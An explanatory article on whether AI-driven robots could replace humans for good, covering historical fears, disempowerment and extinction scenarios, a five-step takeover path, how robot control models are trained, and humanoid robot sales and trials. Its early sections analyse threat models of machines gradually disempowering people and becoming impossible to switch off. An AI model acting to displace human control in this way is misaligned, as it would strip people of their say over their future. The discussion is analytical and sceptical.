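# Could AI-driven robots replace humans, and could it be undone?

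## What would it mean for robots to replace humans for good?

If robots replaced humans, machines run by artificial intelligence (AI) might first take over people's jobs, then the running of governments and armies, and in the worst case humanity's place on Earth. Some AI researchers fear that this could happen quickly and be impossible to undo. Others doubt that it will happen at all, and a few, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, have looked forward to machines as humanity's successors. The subject is much older than the computer and draws on robotics, economics and philosophy.

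Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can search for information, write and run a program, check the result and try again. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", METR, an organisation that times AI systems against skilled people, reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of the computer tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. However, Help Net Security reported in September 2026, in "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI", that people had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

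Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Definitions differ on whether AGI must also be able to do physical work. This matters here because a system that could do every office job but not physical tasks, such as changing a tyre, would still leave plenty of work for people.

A robot is a machine of any shape that senses its surroundings and physically acts on them, such as a welding arm with a camera or a self-driving car. A humanoid robot has arms, hands and roughly human proportions so that it can work in places designed for people. Robots move using actuators, such as the motor in an elbow joint, which turn control signals into movement. An AI agent without actuators can affect the physical world only through people who act on its output or through machines that someone has connected to it.

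### Butler, Čapek and Joy

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. It applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, then four years old, to machinery. Butler wrote that clocks had shrunk into watches much as species change over generations, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. He concluded that people were "creating our own successors" and would one day be to the machines what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people. Machines could not feed themselves, repair themselves or reproduce, and he thought the day when they could was very remote.

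The Czech playwright Karel Čapek (1923) gave robots their name in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. He wrote the play in 1920, and it opened in Prague early the next year, according to a Seton Hill University page on the play. In it, a factory makes Robots from a synthetic living paste, not metal, and sells them as workers who cost three-quarters of a cent an hour. The managers concede that every worker in the world will lose his job, but promise that goods will become so cheap that nobody will mind. Ten years later, American workers have smashed Robots, people have armed the Robots against those workers, and governments have bought Robots as soldiers. The Robots then revolt and kill everyone except one builder, but find that they cannot make more of themselves because the formula is lost.

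By 2000 the worry had moved from satire and theatre to the computer industry. Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote *Why the future doesn't need us* for the magazine Wired. He expected computing power to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. He thought robots differed from earlier dangerous technologies, such as bombs that go off only once, because one robot could build many more.

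### Jobs, control and existence

These writers were not all afraid of the same thing, and the word "replace" covers at least three outcomes that people often run together.

Displacement is the loss of a role, such as a job, a decision or military service, to machines. It has happened many times without people losing control of society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and that people moved into other work. They cite figures showing that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Individual weavers may have lost everything, but workers in general still had wages to spend and could still refuse to work.

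Disempowerment goes further. Kulveit and colleagues define it as being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". It need not involve poverty, let alone death. In a scenario they call relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends, government payments or a universal basic income, while the share of income that labour earns drifts towards zero and AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions. Output grows, but less and less of it has anything to do with what people want. Butler's well-fed horse is in the same position. (Nobody in this scenario need have planned a takeover, which is why its authors call the process gradual.)

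Extinction is the end of the human population. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of possible failures, Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) note that even a disaster that killed billions would fall short of extinction if anyone survived. People live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain separately what would kill the last survivors.

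One proposed explanation, from Moravec in a passage that Joy quotes, is that robot industries could compete for matter, energy and space, raising prices until biological humans could no longer afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues describe similar pressure on land, energy and raw materials. But Moravec also recognized that governments could tax the robot industries and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. On this account, then, disempowerment leads to extinction only if people also lose the power to tax.

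Humans could also go extinct while still in power. In *R.U.R.*, births stop while human managers, shareholders and governments are still in charge. The play also shows that human extinction need not mean lasting replacement, because the Robots that defeat humanity are going to die out too.

### When a change counts as irreversible

A change is irreversible if nobody has a realistic means of restoring the earlier state. The best-known attempt to explain why that matters is the philosopher Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020), which defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". For Ord, losing that potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures. He lists three: a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, and a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. A prosperous population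 with no say over its future might belong in the third group, depending on how bad one thinks that life would be.

Ord did not mean the word "humanity" to exclude the value of successors to Homo sapiens, according to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone who thinks robots could be worthy heirs can therefore accept Ord's definition and still deny that their arrival would be a catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares definitions based on extinction with others based on lost potential, and treats the best reading of "potential" as an open question.

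Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter standard of proof. They count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence on machines nor a temporary handover of decisions meets this standard. A claim of permanence also has to explain what prevents people from regaining control, because even thirty years of failure to do so would not show that they never could.

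Three questions help to sort such explanations: whether reversal is physically possible, whether people can afford it, and whether anyone able to do it wants to.

Human extinction would be physically impossible to reverse, but it is less clear whether a lost skill could be recovered. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a society that has fully handed a capability to AI, and then loses the AI, cannot recover the capability through policy alone. In a simplified version of the model, people who retain a fraction H of a skill relearn it at a speed proportional to H. A society that retained 1 percent would relearn at one-fiftieth of the speed of a society that retained half, and a society that retained nothing would never start. This result depends on an equation that is open to doubt, because manuals, recordings and a handful of hobbyists could give people a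 way to relearn the skill that does not depend on how many practitioners remain. The model is therefore better evidence that recovery could be very slow than that it would be impossible.

In practice, the most important test of whether replacement is permanent is probably whether institutions could afford to reverse it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which rebuilding human expertise would be so expensive for so long that no institution would rationally choose it over the AI systems it already has. The idea is plausible, but the paper leaves it to further research to determine where the threshold lies for any real system.

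Joy's essay includes an extreme version of the same thought, in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions worked out better, until society became too complicated for people to run and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy called the killings criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious, arguing that an off switch works where people can spot the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach, and stop that equipment without causing something worse. Those conditions often hold, but they become harder to meet once hospitals, power grids and food deliveries depend on the system.

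Replacement could become permanent even if nothing prevented its reversal, because the people with the power to reverse it may not want to. In *R.U.R.* the universities petition for fewer Robots because they expect mankind to die out otherwise, but the shareholders refuse, the governments want more soldiers and the manufacturers keep ordering. When asked whether anyone has demanded a complete halt, the factory's Dr. Gall replies that nobody has the courage, since it is more convenient to let Robots do the work. The problem could also take a gentler form. When Joy described his fears to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis meant this as reassurance, but people who have got used to a change may not want to reverse it.

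A change that fails any one of these tests stays in place, but how long it stays depends on which test it fails. An election can change what a government wants within a day, and costs can fall over a decade, but no policy can bring back an extinct species.

### The feared path in five steps

The fear that robots could replace people for good joins several predictions into one sequence:

1. AI masters cognitive work, so that software can do most desk jobs for less than a person costs.
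2. AI controls machines well enough to do physical work in ordinary places.
3. Machines build machines, including the factories and power plants that further machines require.
4. The machines no longer need people, because they can maintain themselves and grow in number without human labour.
5. People can no longer object, because they have lost the wages, votes, strikes and weapons that once gave them a say.

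People dispute every step. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, whereas the calculator took over only arithmetic. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that many of the worst scenarios depend on abilities nobody has yet demonstrated, and that a system can excel at mathematics or software but have little influence outside the setting where people use it. An AI's skill with words and code may not carry over to physical tasks such as gripping objects and keeping its balance.

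Joy called the move from one intelligent robot to a self-copying robot species "only a small step". This looks like the weakest claim in his essay. A robot needs metals, chips, motors and electricity, which thousands of firms now supply, and intelligence alone does not provide them. Machines could become powerful well before they became self-sufficient. Butler's machines, for example, needed people to feed and mend them, and Čapek's Robots won their war but could not replace their dead.

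Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that depends on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, allow that citizens may keep the legal right to decide, alternatives to the machines, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They hold that delegation alone does not prove that the replacement is permanent.

Evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole sequence. Each step can be likely once the earlier ones have happened, while the full sequence is unlikely. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance, to use an illustrative figure, the chance of all five would be 0.8^5, or about 33 percent.

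The arithmetic covers only this one sequence, and the steps could happen in a different order. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to compete with people in decision-making, art and companionship as well as in labour, and much of that requires no robots. People might lose most of their political influence while machines still relied on them for repairs, mining and construction. That would be bad but probably recoverable, because people could refuse to do that work, provided they could still organise.

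## How does an AI assistant come to control a body?

People will have to do repairs, mining and construction until AI can move objects, not just describe them. An AI assistant produces text, whereas a robot's motors need a steady stream of numbers that set where each joint should go. Engineers first connected the two by having a language model choose from a fixed list of actions. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* describes SayCan, a Google system in which the model picked the most suitable of the simple behaviours a robot could already perform. When a researcher typed a request for a drink and a snack after a workout, the robot fetched a bottle of water and then an apple. But the model could not add new behaviours to the list. Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist at Brown University, half-jokingly told the magazine that "the language understanding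 is amazing, and the robots suck".

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements directly, without choosing from a menu of preset actions. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from text and pictures on the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

### From "put the cup in the sink" to a moving arm

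Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put the cup in the sink. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, handles such requests. The paper's robot has two arms on a wheeled base. Four cameras film the scene, and sensors measure the angle of every joint.

The model first turns the request into a smaller one, such as "pick up the cup". It then turns the smaller request into 18 or 19 numbers, depending on the robot, which set targets for the joints and grippers of both arms, the height of the torso and the speed of the wheels. It issues targets at a rate of 50 a second. A simple control program then drives each motor towards its target. In its most basic form, the program follows this rule:

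force = a × (target position − actual position) − b × speed

Engineers choose the constants a and b. The first term pushes harder the further the joint has to go, and the second slows the joint so that the arm does not overshoot. No other software plans the arm's path or checks for collisions.

The part of π0.5 that produces movement works only from the smaller request, so if the planning part wrongly chooses "open the drawer", the arm will open it. Black and colleagues saw the robot make this kind of error, sometimes opening and closing a drawer several times while putting things away.

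Speed is a problem for large networks. A robot that takes 50 commands a second needs a new one every 20 milliseconds, but *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5's successor takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to run on a data-centre chip. The model therefore predicts 50 commands at once, enough for one second of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new batch computed from newer camera images and joint readings. If the cup slips, the arm may carry on for roughly half a second as if it still held the cup, until the next batch brings a correction.

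π0.7 can also work from pictures of the goal. A separate image generator draws what the cameras should show a few seconds later, with the gripper around the handle of the cup, for example. Words like "pick up the cup" leave out where to grip, and a picture can supply it. Each set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds to generate, so the arm keeps moving in the meantime.

A robot that can fall over can't take half a second to react, so the American humanoid robot maker Figure divides control among networks that run at different speeds. In Figure's *Helix*, a slow network interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, while a fast one sends movement commands 200 times a second. Helix 02 adds a third network, which handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. The 200-a-second network uses cameras in the head and palms, fingertip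 sensors and data on the robot's own position, according to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*.

An ordinary AI assistant can serve as the slow planner. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a Google model that talks with people, plans jobs with several steps and passes the movement to whichever vision-language-action model the robot uses. It can also call Google Search. Once someone connects an AI agent to a working action model, the agent can therefore direct a robot as one more tool.

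### How robots learn to move

The action model is harder to get working. Developers usually start with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the model until it outputs the same commands for the same images.

An hour of teleoperation data takes at least an hour of a person's time to record, and people do the same task differently. If half the operators lift a mug by the handle and half by the rim, a network that averages them may close its gripper on the air in between. To measure this problem, Ai and colleagues ranked recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent and on the whole set. Ordinary models could get worse as weaker recordings were added. Models that also received labels for speed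 and quality kept improving, because the labels separated good folding from bad and the researchers could then request good folding.

Training in simulation costs far less, because a program calculates how a virtual robot would move, and thousands of copies can practise at once without breaking anything. Figure used simulation to train its robots to balance. Aruco, a French-language site, reports that the company trained Helix 02's fastest network on over 1,000 hours of human movement data and in more than 200,000 simulated environments, and that the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

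Simulation is a poor way to teach a robot about the messiness of real objects. Scientific American points out that moving a curtain can change the light enough for a camera to lose sight of something, and that a gripper that holds an orange well may fumble an apple. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that simulated data alone cannot prepare a model for the physical world. They have a stake in the question because their company has built its models on real recordings, but few roboticists would claim that anyone can accurately simulate a wet dishcloth.

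In reinforcement learning, the robot tries a task, receives a reward for success, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. This works well for refining a skill the robot partly has, but poorly for learning one from scratch, because early attempts rarely earn a reward and a real robot can break things while it fails. The reward also covers only what someone thought to measure, so a robot rewarded for shirts folded per hour gets no training in being gentle with the buttons.

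Developers combine these methods. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to make its models faster and more reliable at real tasks, training a separate specialist model for each. Ai and colleagues then added recordings of those specialists at work to the training data for π0.7, a single general model. It matched the specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour than they did.

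### Trials in unfamiliar homes

Factory robots have repeated fixed movements for decades. To replace people more widely, robots would have to work in rooms they had never been in, and several recent experiments test whether they can.

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot had to put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in the sink. The researchers averaged each score over ten trials and gave partial credit, so putting half the dishes in the sink scored about 50 percent. They report consistent success at tasks that took two to five minutes, although the robot had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe.

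A second experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of whether the skill will spread. The researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes that none of the versions had trained in. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 did about as well as a model that had trained in the test homes, which suggests that a robot can learn something about kitchens in general from about a hundred homes, at least for simple tidying.

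A year later, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. They ran 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions in a row, and measured the share of instructions the robot followed correctly. π0.7 clearly beat both of its predecessors. Across the paper's experiments, success rates often exceeded 90 percent for familiar tasks and were 60 to 80 percent for unfamiliar tasks, or for familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot. Counting single instructions makes a robot look better than counting finished chores would. At 90 percent per instruction, a robot would follow six in a row correctly only 53 percent of the time if failures were independent.

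The researchers also tested whether a skill learned on one robot body would work on another. They had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light arms, and had no laundry recordings for the UR5e, a heavy industrial arm. When they ran π0.7 on a pair of UR5e arms, it folded a shirt 80 percent of the time. It gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas the people who had steered the small arms often tilted the gripper. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, none of whom had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms before, then made three attempts each by remote control and succeeded 80.6 percent of the time.

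With thirty attempts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the result supports only the claim that performance roughly matched an expert's first try. Operators with a week's practice might do much better.

Physical Intelligence ran all of these trials on its own models, and Ai and colleagues admit that their training set is so large and varied that they cannot be certain which tasks are new. For example, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that was told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made a few false starts and did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then trained a planner on those instructions, and the robot did the job by itself without any new recordings of movement. After a long search of the training data, the researchers found only two recordings of a robot closing an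 air fryer, along with some related material from a public dataset, so the task was not wholly new.

### How big is the data gap?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the journal Science Robotics in 2025 that robots lag behind chatbots by 100,000 years of data. He meant the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Reading roughly ten trillion words at 200 words a minute, without sleep, would take about 95,000 years.

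By comparison, π0.5's household robots spent 400 hours in about 100 homes, which is less than 17 days, or roughly two million times less. By 2026 the gap had narrowed. The ten operators in the shirt-folding test were among the most experienced 2 percent at Physical Intelligence, which implies that the company had at least 500 operators. Those ten averaged 375 hours each. If 1,000 operators had each recorded that many hours, the total would be about 43 years, which is still about 2,300 times too little. This guess overstates the hours per operator, since most have done less.

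However, a robot model can also learn from data that doesn't come from robots, which these ratios don't account for. More than 97 percent of the examples in the first phase of π0.5's training came from sources such as different robots and captioned pictures. When Black and colleagues left out the web data, the model became markedly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. A model can apparently learn what a colander is from the web, so its practice with a robot can go toward learning how to grasp one.

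The number of hours in a dataset is also a poor measure of how much a robot can learn from it. Ten thousand hours of one factory arm packing one kind of box, for example, would do little to help train a kitchen robot. Ai and colleagues retrained their model twice, once without the most varied fifth of their robot data and once without a random fifth. Removing the varied fifth hurt performance on new tasks much more, though the same amount of data remained in both cases.

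Video of people could close much more of the gap, since billions of people use their hands every day and cameras are cheap. π0.7's training data includes footage from cameras that people wore while they worked, and Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that skills begin to carry over from human video to robots as models grow. But video shows where a hand went, not how hard it squeezed, and a human hand does not move like a two-fingered gripper. Video therefore probably helps a robot more with choosing its next step than with carrying it out.

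Goldberg's number is therefore best read as a warning that robots will not advance as fast as chatbots did. He did not think the gap was permanent. He proposed using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then collecting data from them as they work.

### From remote work to physical work

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects the gap to matter much less once AGI arrives. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation call for the spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and continual learning it would need.

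He adds that robots have lacked good control rather than good enough bodies, since even crude hardware can do skilled work when a human controls it. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote control to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch.

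Taken literally, the claim is almost true by definition, because steering a robot from a distance is a remote job, one that Physical Intelligence employs people to do. People disagree about whether an AI that had mastered office work could do that job too.

Sceptics can reply that physical skill depends on data that text and video lack, such as how much force a stuck lid needs. Black and colleagues found some evidence for this when they replaced π0.5's planner with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model with no robot training. They gave it a description of the task and a list of common steps to choose from, and it did worse than every other planner they tried. But an expert human who chose the steps also did worse than π0.5's own planner, and that is no reason to think the human didn't understand kitchens. The test therefore seems to have measured familiarity with one particular robot at least as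 much as physical understanding, and it used a language model from 2023.

The shirt-folding operators succeeded about four times in five, without any warm-up, on arms with which they had never folded a shirt. They could do this because they had handled cloth all their lives and had spent hundreds of hours steering other robots. As Binder would predict, general ability plus a little practice was enough for most attempts. Yet experts in full control still failed about one time in five, so on that robot the hardware, or the means of steering it, was part of the problem.

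The deciding question is probably how quickly a future AI could learn from practice. If it needed only as many attempts as a person needs to get used to a new machine, it could collect the missing data in days. If it needed millions of examples of every kind of physical contact, it could design bridges years before it could plumb a bathroom. Binder assumes fast learning, because he counts continual learning among the skills that remote work demands. He also says that current systems are not close to AGI, so neither the failures nor the successes of today's robots settle whether he is right.

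An AI that could do a robotics engineer's job could train a small, fast network to keep a robot on its feet. Large models are too slow to do this themselves, which is a common objection to the idea that they could control robots, but they would not have to if they could train the smaller network.

### Copying a skill

Every human plumber has to learn plumbing from the beginning, but a robot's skill is stored in a file that can be copied. π0.7 consists of about five billion adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, they would take up 10 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

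Once one robot has learned a skill, developers can copy it to others of the same type. If a task takes 1,000 hours to learn, training a thousand people takes a million hours, and training another thousand takes a million more. A thousand identical robots would need only 1,000 hours in total, or in principle one hour each if they practised in parallel and pooled their recordings. Later robots of the same type would need no practice. Developers can therefore justify spending far more on teaching one skill than any employer would spend on one apprentice, although someone still has to build a body for each copy.

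Mistakes spread in the same way. If one robot mishandles a certain kind of drawer, so will all the others with the same file, whereas human plumbers make different mistakes from one another. A copy may also work less well on a robot with a worn joint or a camera in a slightly different place.

Skills do not yet transfer freely between different types of robot, but transferring them is getting easier. Google DeepMind (2026) says its Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 model can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting customers upload recordings from their own robots, adjust its models to suit those robots, and run the adjusted models on remote servers.

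Where the model runs affects how easily anyone could take away a robot's skill. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off for every customer at once. Google DeepMind's on-device model runs on the robot itself, so an owner who kept the model file might be able to keep using it after the company withdrew it.

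## What can robots do today, and what holds them back?

Copying a robot's skill costs almost nothing, but every copy needs a body, and most industrial robots today are arms bolted to factory floors. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, about five million industrial robots were in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China and almost 38,500 in the United States, the second-largest market.

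DC News' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* gives the federation's totals more exactly as 603,000 robots installed and 5.08 million in use, up 9 percent. That increase is only about 420,000 robots, so roughly 180,000 old ones must have dropped out of the count, and nearly a third of the new robots just replaced them.

Robots with wheels, suction cups or welding guns do far more work today than robots with fingers. A typical factory robot repeats one programmed movement, such as a weld, on parts that always arrive in the same position. Other robots work outside factories. In the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, suppliers reported selling almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. They also reported selling 34.2 million consumer robots, mainly for the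 home.

### Counting humanoids

Estimates of humanoid robot sales in 2025 range from 7,000 to 18,000, partly because people disagree about what to count. The federation's figure of 7,000 covers only robots over 140 centimetres tall for commercial and professional use, which leaves out small models such as the Chinese company Unitree's G1. The research firm Omdia put the total at roughly 13,000, as Ngo reported in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a higher figure, and CGTN (2026) reported that another research firm, IDC, counted about 18,000.

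Companies also disagree about whether a humanoid robot must have legs. The federation does not require them, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The largest maker, AgiBot of Shanghai, sells some of its humanoids on wheels, and Unitree objects to counting those, as El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) explains.

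The estimates for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), while Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and the head of an industry body claimed more than 40,000, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The two research firms have less reason to exaggerate than industry bodies, and they agree that makers shipped almost four times as many humanoids as a year before.

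| Maker | Omdia, all of 2025 | Counterpoint, first half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | 9,700 | 8,400 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | over 7,000 | 5,900 |
| UBTECH | 1,000 | about 1,000 | – |
| Galbot | – | over 1,100 | – |
| Leju | 150 to 500 | 650 | – |
| Tesla, Figure and Agility | 150 to 500 each | – | – |
| World | about 13,000 | over 22,000 | 19,100 |

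Omdia's figures for the smaller makers come from CGTN (2026). Omdia later raised its figure for Unitree to over 5,000, according to Fortune (2026). Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese customers bought more than 85 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*.

Humanoid shipments kept growing in the third quarter. Makers shipped more than 16,000, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to Counterpoint data in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

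### Mostly shows, research and data

Few of these robots do a job that a person used to do. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, 33.6 percent went to entertainment and performances, and 27 percent to research and producing training data. Another 19 percent greeted or guided people in public places. Manufacturing and logistics accounted for 12.8 and 4.9 percent, together about 3,900 robots. Factories installed about 77 times as many ordinary industrial robots in an average six months of 2025.

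Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, reported that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 percent of shipments. The two firms may define their categories differently, since a robot that dances at a shopping centre for a fee is in commercial use. Other evidence supports Counterpoint's account. IDC (2026) placed over 85 percent of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, and that carmakers were testing them in single or double digits per plant.

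Robot use is now growing fastest in service work. IT之家 reports that AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of 2026, and that Galbot's robots have moved from trials to daily operation in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi says factory and warehouse work is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

### Prices and production targets

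IDC's estimate of $440 million in 2025 revenue, divided by its count of 18,000 humanoids, gives an average of about $24,000 each, but prices vary widely. The household robot Neo costs $20,000 and has attracted over 10,000 orders, according to *They're coming for our bodies* (Shah, 2026), an essay highly critical of the industry. According to Money.bg, a prototype of Atlas, the humanoid from Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics, costs about $300,000, and the companies are aiming for $130,000 to $140,000 once mass production begins. Buyers also have to pay for training, maintenance and often a person to supervise.

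The industry's production targets are much larger than its deliveries. According to Shah, Tesla has dismantled car assembly lines at its factory in Fremont, California, and converted them to build its Optimus humanoid. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, hopes to make a million a year. Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped at most 500 humanoids in 2025. Counterpoint gave it a share of around 5 percent, according to Gizmochina (2026), which would be about 800. Even from 800, Tesla would have to increase production about 1,250-fold to reach a million. The converted lines provide floor space, power and experienced workers, but Tesla also needs a supply of motors, gears and robotic hands, and a robot that a million buyers a year would find useful.

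Hyundai has a lower target of 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2028. Money.bg reports that the robots made in 2026 are only for Hyundai and Google DeepMind, and that sales to other customers will start in 2027. According to DC News, as of September 2026 Boston Dynamics had not put Atlas to work on a large scale and was still losing money.

Companies that already make thousands of robots can miss their targets too. AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint's figures imply that it shipped about 14,300 in the first nine months, so it would need to ship almost 26,000 more in the last three to reach even 40,000. Its output is still impressive. AgiBot says it had built 20,000 robots in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot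 report rapid revenue growth* (2026), which fits the research firms' counts for 2025 and 2026 combined.

### Trials at work

Delivery figures don't show whether robots are useful once they arrive. The best evidence would be a long trial in a real workplace, with a published count of every mistake and every time a person stepped in, but such trials are rare.

At Ford's plant in Cologne, the British company Humanoid tested its HMND 01 Alpha, a wheeled robot 220 centimetres tall, on carrying containers of parts and handling large metal pieces. Money.bg reports that the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time, while the partners had expected 50 to 60 percent. It also reports that the robot worked by itself for an hour, twice as long as planned, after an hour of training in a real setting. The article mentions no independent check of these results, so they are best treated as the companies' own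 claims. It also gives six weeks as both the length of the trial and the time from the first talks with Ford to the demonstration, so it is unclear how long the robot worked.

A success rate of 97 percent is less impressive on a production line than in a laboratory. A robot that moved one container a minute would fail about 14 times in an eight-hour shift. That might not matter much if the robot detected each failure and tried again, but if each failure stopped the line until someone walked over, the factory would still need a person nearby.

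In May 2026, Figure's humanoids sorted packages for nine days, and the company also raced a robot against a human worker. Sorting packages suits robots because it repeats the same few movements and mistakes are usually easy to correct. A nine-day run tests endurance better than a short video does, but its length matters less than how many packages went astray, how often staff helped and how many robots took turns. The race measured speed only while it lasted, but an employer needs to know how much work a robot will do over several years, including the days it spends under repair.

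AgiBot's experience in factories shows how much work it takes to set up a robot. Its first workstation took about four months to get running, but each later copy took one to two weeks, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. Copying the skill file may take minutes, but people still have to install the robot, position the equipment around it and check that everything works. These set-up times are more believable and informative than the company's claim that its robots tell good products from faulty ones with 100 percent success, which is hard to trust from a manufacturer without knowing how many products the robots checked.

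### Moravec's paradox

A machine that can pass a law exam can still have trouble handling a box of parts. In the 1980s Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

He explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing, moving and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made those skills so automatic that people do not notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it. So how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

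Robots have since overcome part of the paradox. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg says that humanoids can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person, but still cannot tie a sneaker or chop vegetables.

Tying a shoelace is harder for a robot than doing a backflip. A backflip mostly involves a hard, flat floor and the robot's own body, whose weight and shape its makers know exactly. A program can simulate these well enough for the robot to practise millions of times. A shoelace bends, slips and disappears behind the fingers that hold it, and every shoe is a little different.

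### Touch and hands

People rely on touch for much of this work. Someone who picks up a wet glass feels it start to slip and tightens their grip before they could see it move. A camera is a poor substitute because the hand usually hides the point of contact. Some robots, including the Figure humanoid that Helix 02 controls, have touch sensors in their fingertips, but a human hand has thousands of touch receptors spread over soft skin that also cushions and grips.

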